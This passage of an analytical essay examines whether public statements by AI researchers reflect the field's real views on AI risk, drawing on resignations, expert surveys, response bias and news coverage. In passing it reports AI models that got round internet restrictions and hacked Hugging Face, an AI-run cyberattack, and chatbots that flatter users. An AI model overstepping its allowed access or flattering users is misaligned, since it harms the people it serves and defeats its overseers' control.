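People who resign in protest are a small and unusual part of those who leave. Fortune (2024) lists eight other safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, including its co-founder John Schulman. Few of them explained their departures as bluntly as Leike did. Sutskever, who resigned in the same week as Leike, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. He did not present his departure as a protest about safety, though reporters have often described it as one.

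A researcher who leaves quietly may fully agree with Leike's criticism but want to keep her friends. She may also have left for a higher salary, or because she was tired. Anyone who counts only resignation letters will conclude that nearly everyone who leaves an AI company is frightened, because people who leave for ordinary reasons rarely write public letters about it.

Departures also influence each other. Punto Informatico reports that after Coxon resigned, three people from Google DeepMind (Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels) and Joe Benton of Anthropic also left. Robinson wrote that he agreed with other staff who had recently gone. Some of them may have been thinking about leaving for months and felt braver after seeing how many people listened to Coxon. The public then hears several warnings in quick succession that are not entirely independent, and journalists who had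 just written about one resignation were probably looking for the next.

Former employees still have to keep their companies' secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit contract but remained bound by his employee confidentiality agreement. Robinson must have known a great deal about how OpenAI prepared 12 launches. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports several failures from his essay, including the swarm of agents and a model that got round its internet restrictions, but OpenAI had already made those failures public. His readers learned what an insider thought of them but little about what else had gone wrong.

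Leaving also changes what a person stands to gain. A former employee who hopes for a grant from a donor worried about extinction has a reason to stress the danger, and one who hopes for a book contract has a reason to make the story dramatic. One who might want the old job back, as Coxon said he might, has a reason to be polite. What former employees say may therefore differ from what they would have said while employed if their employers had let them.

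Researchers who leave for reasons unrelated to their opinions would make a fairer comparison. When a company closes an office or cuts a whole team, it dismisses worried and unworried people together, and few of them are in dispute with it over safety. If many began to criticise the company's handling of risk in the following year, fear of losing their jobs had probably kept them quiet. But some would have accepted severance pay in return for a promise not to criticise the company, so their silence would be as hard to interpret as it was before they left.

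## What do AI researchers say in surveys?

Researchers have less to fear from an anonymous survey than from a newspaper interview, because they can usually say they distrust AI companies without having to explain themselves to a manager. Surveys are therefore the best available check on whether the researchers the public hears from are typical of the field. But most researchers ignore the invitations, and the answers of those who reply depend heavily on the question.

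### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024, the team at University College London (UCL) invited a random sample of 99,516 people who had posted AI papers since 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before peer review. The team analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government.

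About 87% of the researchers surveyed thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Another 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey.

The UCL team also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning each reply to as many as three. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%). About 5% named hype, and only about 3% named existential risk, which the team defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI.

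The 3% figure depends partly on how the team drew its categories. It put another 4% of replies under "alignment and control", which concerns whether AI will do what people want, 2% under "advanced AI" and 1% under "disempowerment". One researcher feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable, which many people would call an existential risk. Counting all four categories would still put the share at no more than about 10%, and lower if some replies fell into more than one.

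Many AI researchers see both high risks and high benefits in AI. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 41% held this view, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive. A journalist who looks for one alarmed expert and one optimistic one will probably leave out the most common view.

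### How likely researchers think extinction is

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It asks them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

The 2023 round had 2,778 participants, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts put several versions of the extinction question to different people, and 1,321 of them answered the most general one. Their median answer was 5%, so at least half gave that figure or more. The mean was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026) reports these figures in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which compares them with the answers of AI models. After Kauk excluded the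 most extreme tenth of the researchers' answers, the rest still ranged from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. Across all versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least 25%. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter gave it 1% or less.

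The doubling probably overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, like 5% or 10%, so the median can jump when fairly few change their minds. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so the two rounds may have reached somewhat different people.

The researchers also disagreed about the best pace for AI development. When AI Impacts asked what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. They agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

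### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

The UCL team asked people what worried them most, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will one day destroy humanity may well say she worries most about people using it to spread lies, because she is certain that is happening today.

AI Impacts found a similar ranking of concerns when it asked researchers about specific dangers over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Both surveys therefore seem to show that most researchers take extreme risks seriously but fewer put them first.

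A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 400 million deaths, but few people rank their worries by multiplying probabilities and deaths, so respondents could believe in that chance without naming extinction first. Some may also have been thinking of permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, and others may have written down a number without much thought. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

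Both results are easy to misreport. The other 97% of researchers did not say they had no fear of extinction, so it is wrong to report that only 3% fear it. The question behind the 10% figure also included other disasters, so it does not show that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction. The AI Impacts figures are good evidence that many researchers do not dismiss the danger, but poor evidence of how large it is.

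### Do company researchers worry less?

Company and university researchers differ much more in their opinion of companies than in their fear of extinction. Karanam, who sorted most of the UCL replies, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% of respondents in both industry and academia named existential risk. In 2023, the median estimate of this risk was at least 5% among researchers in both sectors, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. If company scientists talk about extinction in public less often than professors do, these results give little reason to think it is because they fear it less.

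Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows the clearest difference between experts at universities and those at private companies. Pew surveyed 1,013 American experts who had written papers or spoken at AI-related conferences. 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

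Company experts may know their firms better, or may have joined because they already approved of them. Their salaries could also make them more forgiving. They do not seem to be more trusting in general, since the two groups had similar confidence in the government. Still, 39% is a large minority. Pew counted experts at any private company, so its figure may include, for example, a data scientist at an insurer who distrusts OpenAI. That makes it a poor measure of how many frontier company staff distrust their own employer.

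*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts and compared academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers. Industry professionals were slightly more likely than academics to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers strongly disagreed, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry and only about ten were safety researchers, so replacing a few respondents could have noticeably changed the averages for these two groups.

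| Question | University researchers | Company researchers | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named existential risk as their greatest worry | About 3% | About 3% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Companies should need explicit permission to train AI on people's work | 47% | 43% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly | 60% | 39% | Pew Research Center |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated (average, 1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.57 | Field |
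| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (average, 1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.71 | Field |

Company researchers were almost as likely as academics to support requiring explicit permission from every writer and artist whose work is used as training data, even though such a rule would be expensive for AI companies. This suggests that company researchers don't simply adopt their employers' interests.

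On other questions, company researchers sounded more like their employers. They agreed more often that the public worries too much about AI, according to O'Donovan and colleagues, and were more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% against 4%). But they also named lost jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%), a worry that is unlikely to help sell AI.

A researcher who complains about hype may mean that companies exaggerate what their products can do, or that campaigners exaggerate the chance of extinction, so the complaint doesn't necessarily play down the danger. Company researchers have reason to notice both kinds of exaggeration, because they see how a product is advertised and where it fails.

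Field's results also show that the answers to a single question can mislead. About 43% of the experts agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Some must have agreed with both, perhaps because they think the danger is smaller than activists claim but large enough to deserve attention.

Many of these experts knew little about the arguments for extreme risk. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate the risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried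 also have more reason to read about the subject, so the worry could come first.

### Do senior researchers worry more?

Samuel Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority is harder to test. The UCL team compared researchers by gender, sector and several of their opinions, but not by career stage. Field recorded how long people had worked in machine learning but did not report whether people with more experience worried more.

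In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, junior authors were about 1.5 times as likely to respond as senior ones, and academics were more likely to respond than people in industry by a similar margin. Margaret Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she does not usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She thought such surveys were likely to attract people with less email, and therefore "more junior people".

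If Marks's claim holds across the field, a survey with too many junior researchers will make the field look less worried than it is. The effect may be small. AI Impacts says that, apart from gender, the main group that differed substantially in both response rate and opinion was people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, who responded less often and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. This suggests that junior and senior authors in the sample did not disagree very much, but junior and senior staff at frontier companies, whom Marks was talking about, might still disagree.

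Gender may matter more than employer or career stage for some questions. In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 36% of female experts. University and company experts differed less than this in their confidence in companies.

### The dispute over the questions

AI Impacts also invited Dietterich to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume someone would eventually build a machine better than people at every task, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would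 cause it.

In a related criticism, O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. Their own open question avoids this, but it captures only the first concern that came to mind. A researcher who wrote "fake news" had no way to add that he was nearly as worried about extinction.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, accepts that experts' forecasts are unreliable. She thinks the answers are still useful because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. If many researchers give extinction a substantial probability, that claim is false, even if their numbers are bad predictions. She also says the survey does not rush respondents to the topic of extinction. Half of them answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and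 inequality, before any question mentioned it.

The wording of a question can still change the results by decades. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. The two questions are not identical, but it is hard to see why the answers should be 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, lists sensitivity to wording among the known problems of expert surveys.

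Another team got far lower estimates of extinction risk by changing how it asked. It first told people the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

Grace doubts that this explains her results. She argues that someone who meant one in a million would probably have written 0% or 1% rather than 5%. She also knows of only one such experiment. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave slightly higher estimates than the others. But AI Impacts could test the objection directly by giving a random half of its next respondents the lightning example.

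### Who pays for the surveys?

AI Impacts has received money from Coefficient Giving and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Some researchers suspect this funding influenced the survey questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, told Scientific American that some people in AI feel the focus on extinction takes attention away from other issues.

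Grace replies that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money goes to respondents, who get about $50 each so that people without strong opinions will also take part. She says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then add bias deliberately. She has also written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction.

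These are good answers to the charge that funders paid for a particular result, but the funders may still have chosen a group that already wanted to ask about extinction. A foundation worried about jobs might have funded a survey with three questions about unemployment and none about extinction.

The other surveys also have their own leanings. The ERA Fellowship in Cambridge supported Field's work, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the fellowship. The UCL team thinks AI safety research has concentrated too much on speculative dangers, and it presents the 3% figure as a correction. Each team asked the kind of question it thought mattered most, though these leanings don't make the numbers wrong.

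### Researchers who don't answer

AI Impacts argues that its 2023 survey was more reliable than UCL's, partly because 15% of the people it contacted took part, compared with 4% in the UCL survey. The UCL team reports 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct, because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started the survey but the team analysed only 4,260 responses. AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, so the fairer comparison is probably with 7.6%.

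In either case, the great majority did not reply, and the results would be misleading if worried people were much more likely to reply than others. AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in its invitation. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so very few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.

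The best evidence against a large bias comes from researchers who said they had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to use the survey to promote a cause, but their median estimate was also 5%. Korzekwa and co-authors report in their journal article on the 2023 survey that most groups responded at similar rates, except women, who took part about a third less often than average but made up only around a tenth of the people contacted.

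None of this shows what non-respondents think. If researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of disaster were twice as likely as everyone else to respond in December 2024, their true share would be about 34%, not 51%. That would be a large error, but a third of the field would still be far more than a few eccentrics.

### Who is missing, and what has changed

The surveys are least informative about the staff of frontier AI companies, who are at the centre of the public debate. AI Impacts thinks these staff are probably under-represented in its latest survey, because their employers now publish less at the conferences it uses to find people to invite. The rules that delay a DeepMind scientist's paper may therefore also keep her out of the survey. Engineers who train models but never write papers are not invited.

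Surveys of specialists in AI risk have the same gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 such experts from around the world, only nine of whom worked for a frontier AI company. Nine people are too few to show what thousands of employees think, especially if the companies differ as much as the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest.

The large surveys are also old by AI standards. UCL, Pew and AI Impacts all finished collecting answers by the end of 2024, long before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and more than a thousand company employees signed a letter about the pace of development. Researchers may have become more worried since then, though some may have become less worried, perhaps because two more years passed without the disaster they had feared.

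More recent evidence comes from much smaller groups. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep their most advanced systems for internal use.

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian summary. Almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. About 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. But nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the main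 dangers came from how people would use it.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. This may be the same Cybernews poll, with those who wanted to stop added to those who wanted to slow down. These figures don't show that opinion has shifted since December 2024, when 34% preferred a slower pace, because the questions and samples were different. With only 103 respondents, chance alone could also move a result by almost ten percentage points in either direction.

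## In which direction do these filters bias what the public hears?

Jobs, contracts, shares and journalists' habits all affect how often researchers speak publicly about AI risk. These filters bias what the public hears if they hold back worried researchers more than unworried ones, or the reverse. Nobody has measured how often each group speaks, so all the speaking rates below are invented for illustration.

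### The arithmetic

A group's speaking rate is the share of its members who state their view of AI risk in public. The odds of hearing a worried rather than an unworried voice depend on two things:

public odds = true odds × (speaking rate of the worried ÷ speaking rate of the unworried)

Suppose 40% of researchers are worried. If they speak publicly twice as often as the rest, they make up 57% of the public voices. If they speak half as often, they make up 25%. Someone who judged the field by its public voices would conclude that most researchers are worried in the first case and that only a quarter are in the second, although researchers' opinions are the same in both.

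Silence does no harm to the balance within a group if worried and unworried members are equally quiet. It can still distort the total when one group is quieter than another and the two hold different opinions:

| Group | Worried | Unworried | Speaking rate | Worried voices | Unworried voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 academics | 150 | 350 | 10% | 15 | 35 |
| 500 company researchers | 250 | 250 | 2% | 5 | 5 |
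| Total | 400 | 600 | | 20 | 40 |

In this example, 40% of all researchers are worried, but only 20 of the 60 who speak publicly are, or 33%. Nobody stays quiet because of their opinion. The public hears less worry because company researchers are both more worried and less likely to speak.

If the less worried group speaks less often, the bias goes the other way. In the Pew survey, 60% of university experts and 39% of company experts had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. In a population with equal numbers of each, 49.5% would lack confidence. But if the university experts spoke five times as often as the company experts, 56.5% of the voices the public heard would be distrustful. Experts would then seem more distrustful of AI companies than they are.

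Filters can also partly cancel each other out. Suppose worried researchers speak publicly half as often as their colleagues, but reporters are three times as likely to quote them when they do. Each worried researcher would then be quoted 1.5 times as often as each of the others. If 40% of researchers were worried, the public would hear equally from both groups.

Fame can matter more than any of this. If newspapers quote each of the 60 people in the table once, a third of the quotations come from worried people. If they quote one famous, worried academic 41 times and everyone else once, 60 of the 100 quotations do.

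### The case that the public hears too little worry

The people who know most about unreleased AI systems also have the most to lose by talking about them. An engineer who tells a reporter that her company's new model is unsafe may lose her job and unvested shares, while a colleague who praises it faces no such risk. If such pressures are common, unworried employees will speak more freely than worried ones. The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" makes much the same argument.

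The direction of the bias is hard to test, because no one has compared how often worried and unworried employees speak. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Of the articles that cited someone currently at a company, 30% focused mainly on AI's risks, faults and other drawbacks, compared with 56% of those that cited a former employee.

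The difference was larger for people with a stake in the product under discussion. Of the articles that cited only such people, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that cited none.

These results fit the idea that people speak more critically once they have left a company, but they don't prove it. Only 32 articles cited a former employee, and Vicsek and colleagues coded the tone of whole articles, not what each source said. An article's subject may also have determined both its source and its tone, since a reporter covering a scandal will look for a former employee and one covering a product launch will call the company's press office.

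Researchers with industry ties also get disproportionate media attention. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted appearances in major news outlets up to September 2019 by the 150 most cited academic AI experts in Britain and the same number in the United States. The 16% with ties to industry received about 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. Experts' citation counts had no clear relation to how often journalists mentioned them.

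Press offices probably explain part of this. One British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute team about getting at least one email a day about AI. Reporters with little time also go back to sources who answer quickly and speak well, and some reuse quotations from other newspapers. But companies had been hiring famous academics, so some of these people may have been in the news before they had industry ties.

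Later work reached similar conclusions. Tech Policy Press published an analysis of the *New York Times* in early 2024 which found that people from the commercial technology industry disproportionately influenced its AI reporting. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute, concluded from the research that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take claims about what AI can do at face value.

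Hearing more from industry does not necessarily make the public less worried, though. A company scientist quoted in a newspaper in 2018 was probably talking about a new product. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI, and newspaper quotes from them today may well leave readers more frightened.

Employers can also discourage sceptics, especially where the chief executive often warns of catastrophe. The pressure on employees therefore has a clear direction only for criticism of their own company, which it discourages. On the dangers of AI in general, it may keep worried people quiet at one company and unworried people quiet at another.

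### The case that the public hears too much worry

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, thinks big companies exaggerate the danger of AI on purpose. In 2023 he said they hoped to use the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring about strict regulation, according to Business Insider.

Public fear of AI could benefit OpenAI. If a frightened government required a year of safety tests before anyone could release a large model, OpenAI could afford to wait, but a start-up with twenty employees might run out of money. An organisation that gives its models away would find it even harder to comply, because it cannot control what people do with a model after they download it. The rules would restrict OpenAI somewhat, but they would also remove many of its competitors. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that companies turn regulation to their own advantage.

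Yann LeCun made the same accusation while he was at Meta. Futurism reports that he complained of "fear-mongering campaigns" and warned against letting a few companies decide how to regulate AI. He repeated the accusation after Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy responded to the findings by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun said that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would hurt open models.

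David Sacks, who advised Donald Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (The Decoder). He was still making that accusation in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that he had also called the company's plans "hubristic".

This theory cannot explain everyone who warns about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have no chatbot to protect from competitors, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before he owned any of its shares. The theory also doesn't fit OpenAI very well, since employees say the company used to resist regulation and that they had to push it towards working with lawmakers.

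The critics also disagree about whether alarm is good for business. Another critic in the same Fortune article blamed Dario Amodei for adding to the public's negative view of AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data centres. Both complaints could be right if the whole industry is harmed by the bad publicity and only Anthropic gains from the rules. But Anthropic needs data centres too, and it told investors that its public positions had already drawn criticism from influential politicians.

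LeCun's employer, Meta, relied on open models, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* points out, so rules against them would have hurt the company. Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI guy* interprets his remarks as an attempt to talk regulators out of new laws. If a commercial interest were enough to dismiss Amodei's warnings, it would also be enough to dismiss LeCun's reassurances.

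Warnings about a model's dangers can also advertise it, because they make the model sound capable. When Anthropic announced the security skills of its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, LeCun wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was answering a post in which Aisle, an AI security company, claimed that smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same work.

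If Aisle was right, Anthropic had overstated how special its model was. That would hardly be reassuring, because more people could then already use AI to find weaknesses in other people's software. LeCun's charge of "self-delusion" seems to be that Anthropic believes its own warnings, not that it invents them to sell a product.

The Decoder reports that LeCun has also called Amodei intellectually dishonest for warning about human-level AI while trying to build it. Many people at Anthropic would answer that somebody will build it anyway and that a careful company should build it first. That answer is convenient for them, and it may be wrong. But even if Amodei is being hypocritical, his warnings could still be correct.

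The public could hear too much worry about AI even if every company were honest. Funders who fear extinction may pay people who already agree with them to write about risk, while researchers who think the danger is tiny rarely have an employer who wants an article saying so. They would have to write it in their own time, on a subject that bores them, and might expect angry replies.

Ng and LeCun are obvious exceptions. In May 2026 LeCun was also arguing against predictions of mass unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). But both men were famous before the argument about extinction began, and they can easily get a hearing. We can't tell from their cases how many less famous sceptics have decided that speaking publicly isn't worth the effort.

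The public also hears unworried messages about AI from sources other than risk commentary. AI companies, for example, spend heavily on advertising how useful their products are. Someone who sees ten of these advertisements and one interview with Hinton has heard about risk only from a worried scientist, but has heard mostly good things about AI overall.

### Do journalists prefer alarm?

News about AI became more alarming after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites over a period split evenly before and after the launch. They used software to label what each sentence about AI described, such as someone making a statement or giving a warning. Warnings tripled as a share of those labels. The share of articles that used some language of danger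 rose from 38% to 45%.

Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before the launch and about two-thirds afterwards. Broad or unexplained threats, such as "the risks of AI", roughly doubled to around 29%. Much of the rest of the increase came from specific problems like fraud, which ChatGPT had made easier.

That does not show that journalists prefer alarm. The collection ended on 31 May 2023, so it covers the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. Reporters may have written more about warnings because there were more of them. Testing journalists' preferences would require comparing what researchers said with what newspapers printed, but Ryazanov and colleagues compared news with earlier news.

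Newspapers in some countries are more negative in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two AI models to judge the tone and "moral" of 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, dated January 2022 to September 2024. For comparison, 4,000 of the articles were about subjects other than AI. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, against 13 to 15% elsewhere, but 41% of the North American articles on other subjects were also negative.

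North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary lesson about AI. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for the articles' more negative tone, the gap fell to 5 points. Most of the extra caution may therefore come from habits that have little to do with AI.

Before ChatGPT, news coverage of AI was more favourable than either side of the extinction debate would suggest. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker studied newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States from late 2020 to late 2022 in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*. Human readers found mostly favourable views of AI, often about its practical uses. Journalists supplied 63% of the interpretations themselves, business people 13% and scientists under 12%.

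Scientists tended to appear in articles that presented AI as either a salvation or a catastrophe, perhaps because editors turn to professors when they want someone to discuss the fate of humanity. But scientists also tended to appear in articles that stressed how limited or uncertain the technology was, so journalists did not use them only for drama.

University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil were more critical of AI from 2020 to 2023 than people had assumed. In the three American papers that Vicsek and colleagues read, however, AI's technical shortcomings were the drawback mentioned most often before ChatGPT, appearing in 53% of the articles. Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to human existence, and five mentioned massive job losses.

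So the balance of the news has changed over time, and complaints about hype in 2021 and about doom in 2026 may both be fair. The small number of people journalists quote has probably changed less. In the Reuters Institute count, the ten most mentioned scholars in each country received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the experts had none. The Conversation reports a similar habit in Canada, where Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. One journalist there thought nobody was better placed to talk about AI than the people who build it.

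The habit of calling the same experts doesn't bias coverage in a fixed direction, because it spreads whatever those experts believe. When Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in 2023, newspapers could print more warnings just by continuing to call them, even if editors had no new preference for warnings.

The University College London survey argues that the public mainly loses variety, because researchers' wide range of views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", including heads of AI companies and evangelists for the technology (Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*).

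### Does the kind of risk matter more than the amount?

Companies may tolerate talk about what AI could do to humanity one day but restrict evidence of what their own products do now. The public would then hear a lot about future risks but little about the chatbots it uses every day.

Several of the earlier cases fit this pattern. Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and kept his job at Anthropic. Google's reviewers let a team publish a paper on recommendation systems after the team removed every reference to Google products. Many comments on *Pacing the Frontier* expressed fear about the industry, but almost none complained about the writer's own employer. Researchers who left a company mostly kept the same view of the danger but criticized the company more.

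*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as misinformation, persuasion, and medical or financial advice. Research on ethics and bias now came only from the universities.

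Strauss and colleagues also noticed that when companies do report harm from their products, they blame customers who misuse them. Anthropic, for example, has described how criminals used Claude for recruitment fraud and malware. A study of whether lonely teenagers become too attached to a chatbot would instead raise questions about the company that designed it, and might help someone sue that company.

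But the universities' share was hardly higher, with only 6% of their papers addressing these high-stakes problems. Professors have no product to protect, so fear of an employer cannot explain their figure. They may lack the evidence, since the companies hold the records of what users ask and what the models answer. If so, a company can prevent this research by keeping its records private, without having to stop professors from publishing. The 4% and 6% also come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, which would miss papers that mention such problems only in the text.

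Other cases do not fit this pattern at all. While at Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma published research showing that chatbots, including Anthropic's, flatter their users. Google allowed its researchers to report that language models could reproduce copyrighted text. OpenAI publishes safety reports on its models and disclosed that the models had hacked Hugging Face.

Some restrictions also covered subjects that had little to do with a particular product. Timnit Gebru's disputed paper discussed the harms of language models in general. OpenAI's economists reportedly found it harder to publish general predictions of job losses. Google DeepMind researchers said the company had held back work on weaknesses in the models of a competitor, OpenAI.

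It may be more accurate to say that companies restrict claims that could soon harm their business and that they have not chosen to make themselves. A warning about extinction in ten years will not lose OpenAI customers this month, but a study of layoffs might, even if it never mentions ChatGPT. A company can accept a safety report that lists its model's faults because it decides what goes into the report and can describe its safeguards there too.

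This description fits more of the cases, but it is loose enough to fit almost any result, so it needs a prediction that could fail. If it is right, companies should approve bad news more readily when it comes with a remedy. Jeff Dean at Google and Jason Kwon at OpenAI both wanted more attention to solutions, which gives the prediction a little support. Several company papers about serious faults with no known fix would count against it.

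Hubinger's statement still doesn't fit this view well. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superhuman AI safe, which is a fault without a remedy, while the company was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic may tolerate more public criticism from its staff than its competitors do, or the fault may have seemed too distant to frighten investors.

If the kind of warning the public hears matters more than the amount, people who hear too much alarm and people who hear too little are partly arguing about different things. Ng can be right that the public hears a great deal about extinction while the "Right to Warn" signatories are also right that it hears too little from inside the companies. Nor does a month of headlines about extinction help a mother decide whether her son should ask a chatbot about his medicine.

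### How to weigh a statement

How strongly a public warning indicates private worry depends on the speaker's position. Suppose the head of an AI company has a 60% chance of warning about extinction if he is privately worried, and a 30% chance even if he is not, because warnings are also useful to him. His warning then doubles the odds that he is worried. Suppose a junior engineer has a 5% chance of speaking if she is worried and a 0.5% chance if she is not. Her warning multiplies the odds that she is worried by ten.

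The same made-up numbers also imply that a reader can learn more from the executive's silence than from the engineer's. If the executive says nothing, the odds that he is worried fall by about 43%. If the engineer says nothing, the odds that she is worried fall by less than 5%, because she would probably have kept quiet even if she were worried.

All of this concerns only what people believe. The engineer may be sincere and still wrong, and the executive may be right even if he speaks out of self-interest. Discounting everyone with an interest would leave hardly anyone to listen to. Amodei sells AI, Ng founded a company that teaches it, LeCun needs investors for a different kind of AI, and a professor who studies extinction may depend on people who fear it for her next grant.

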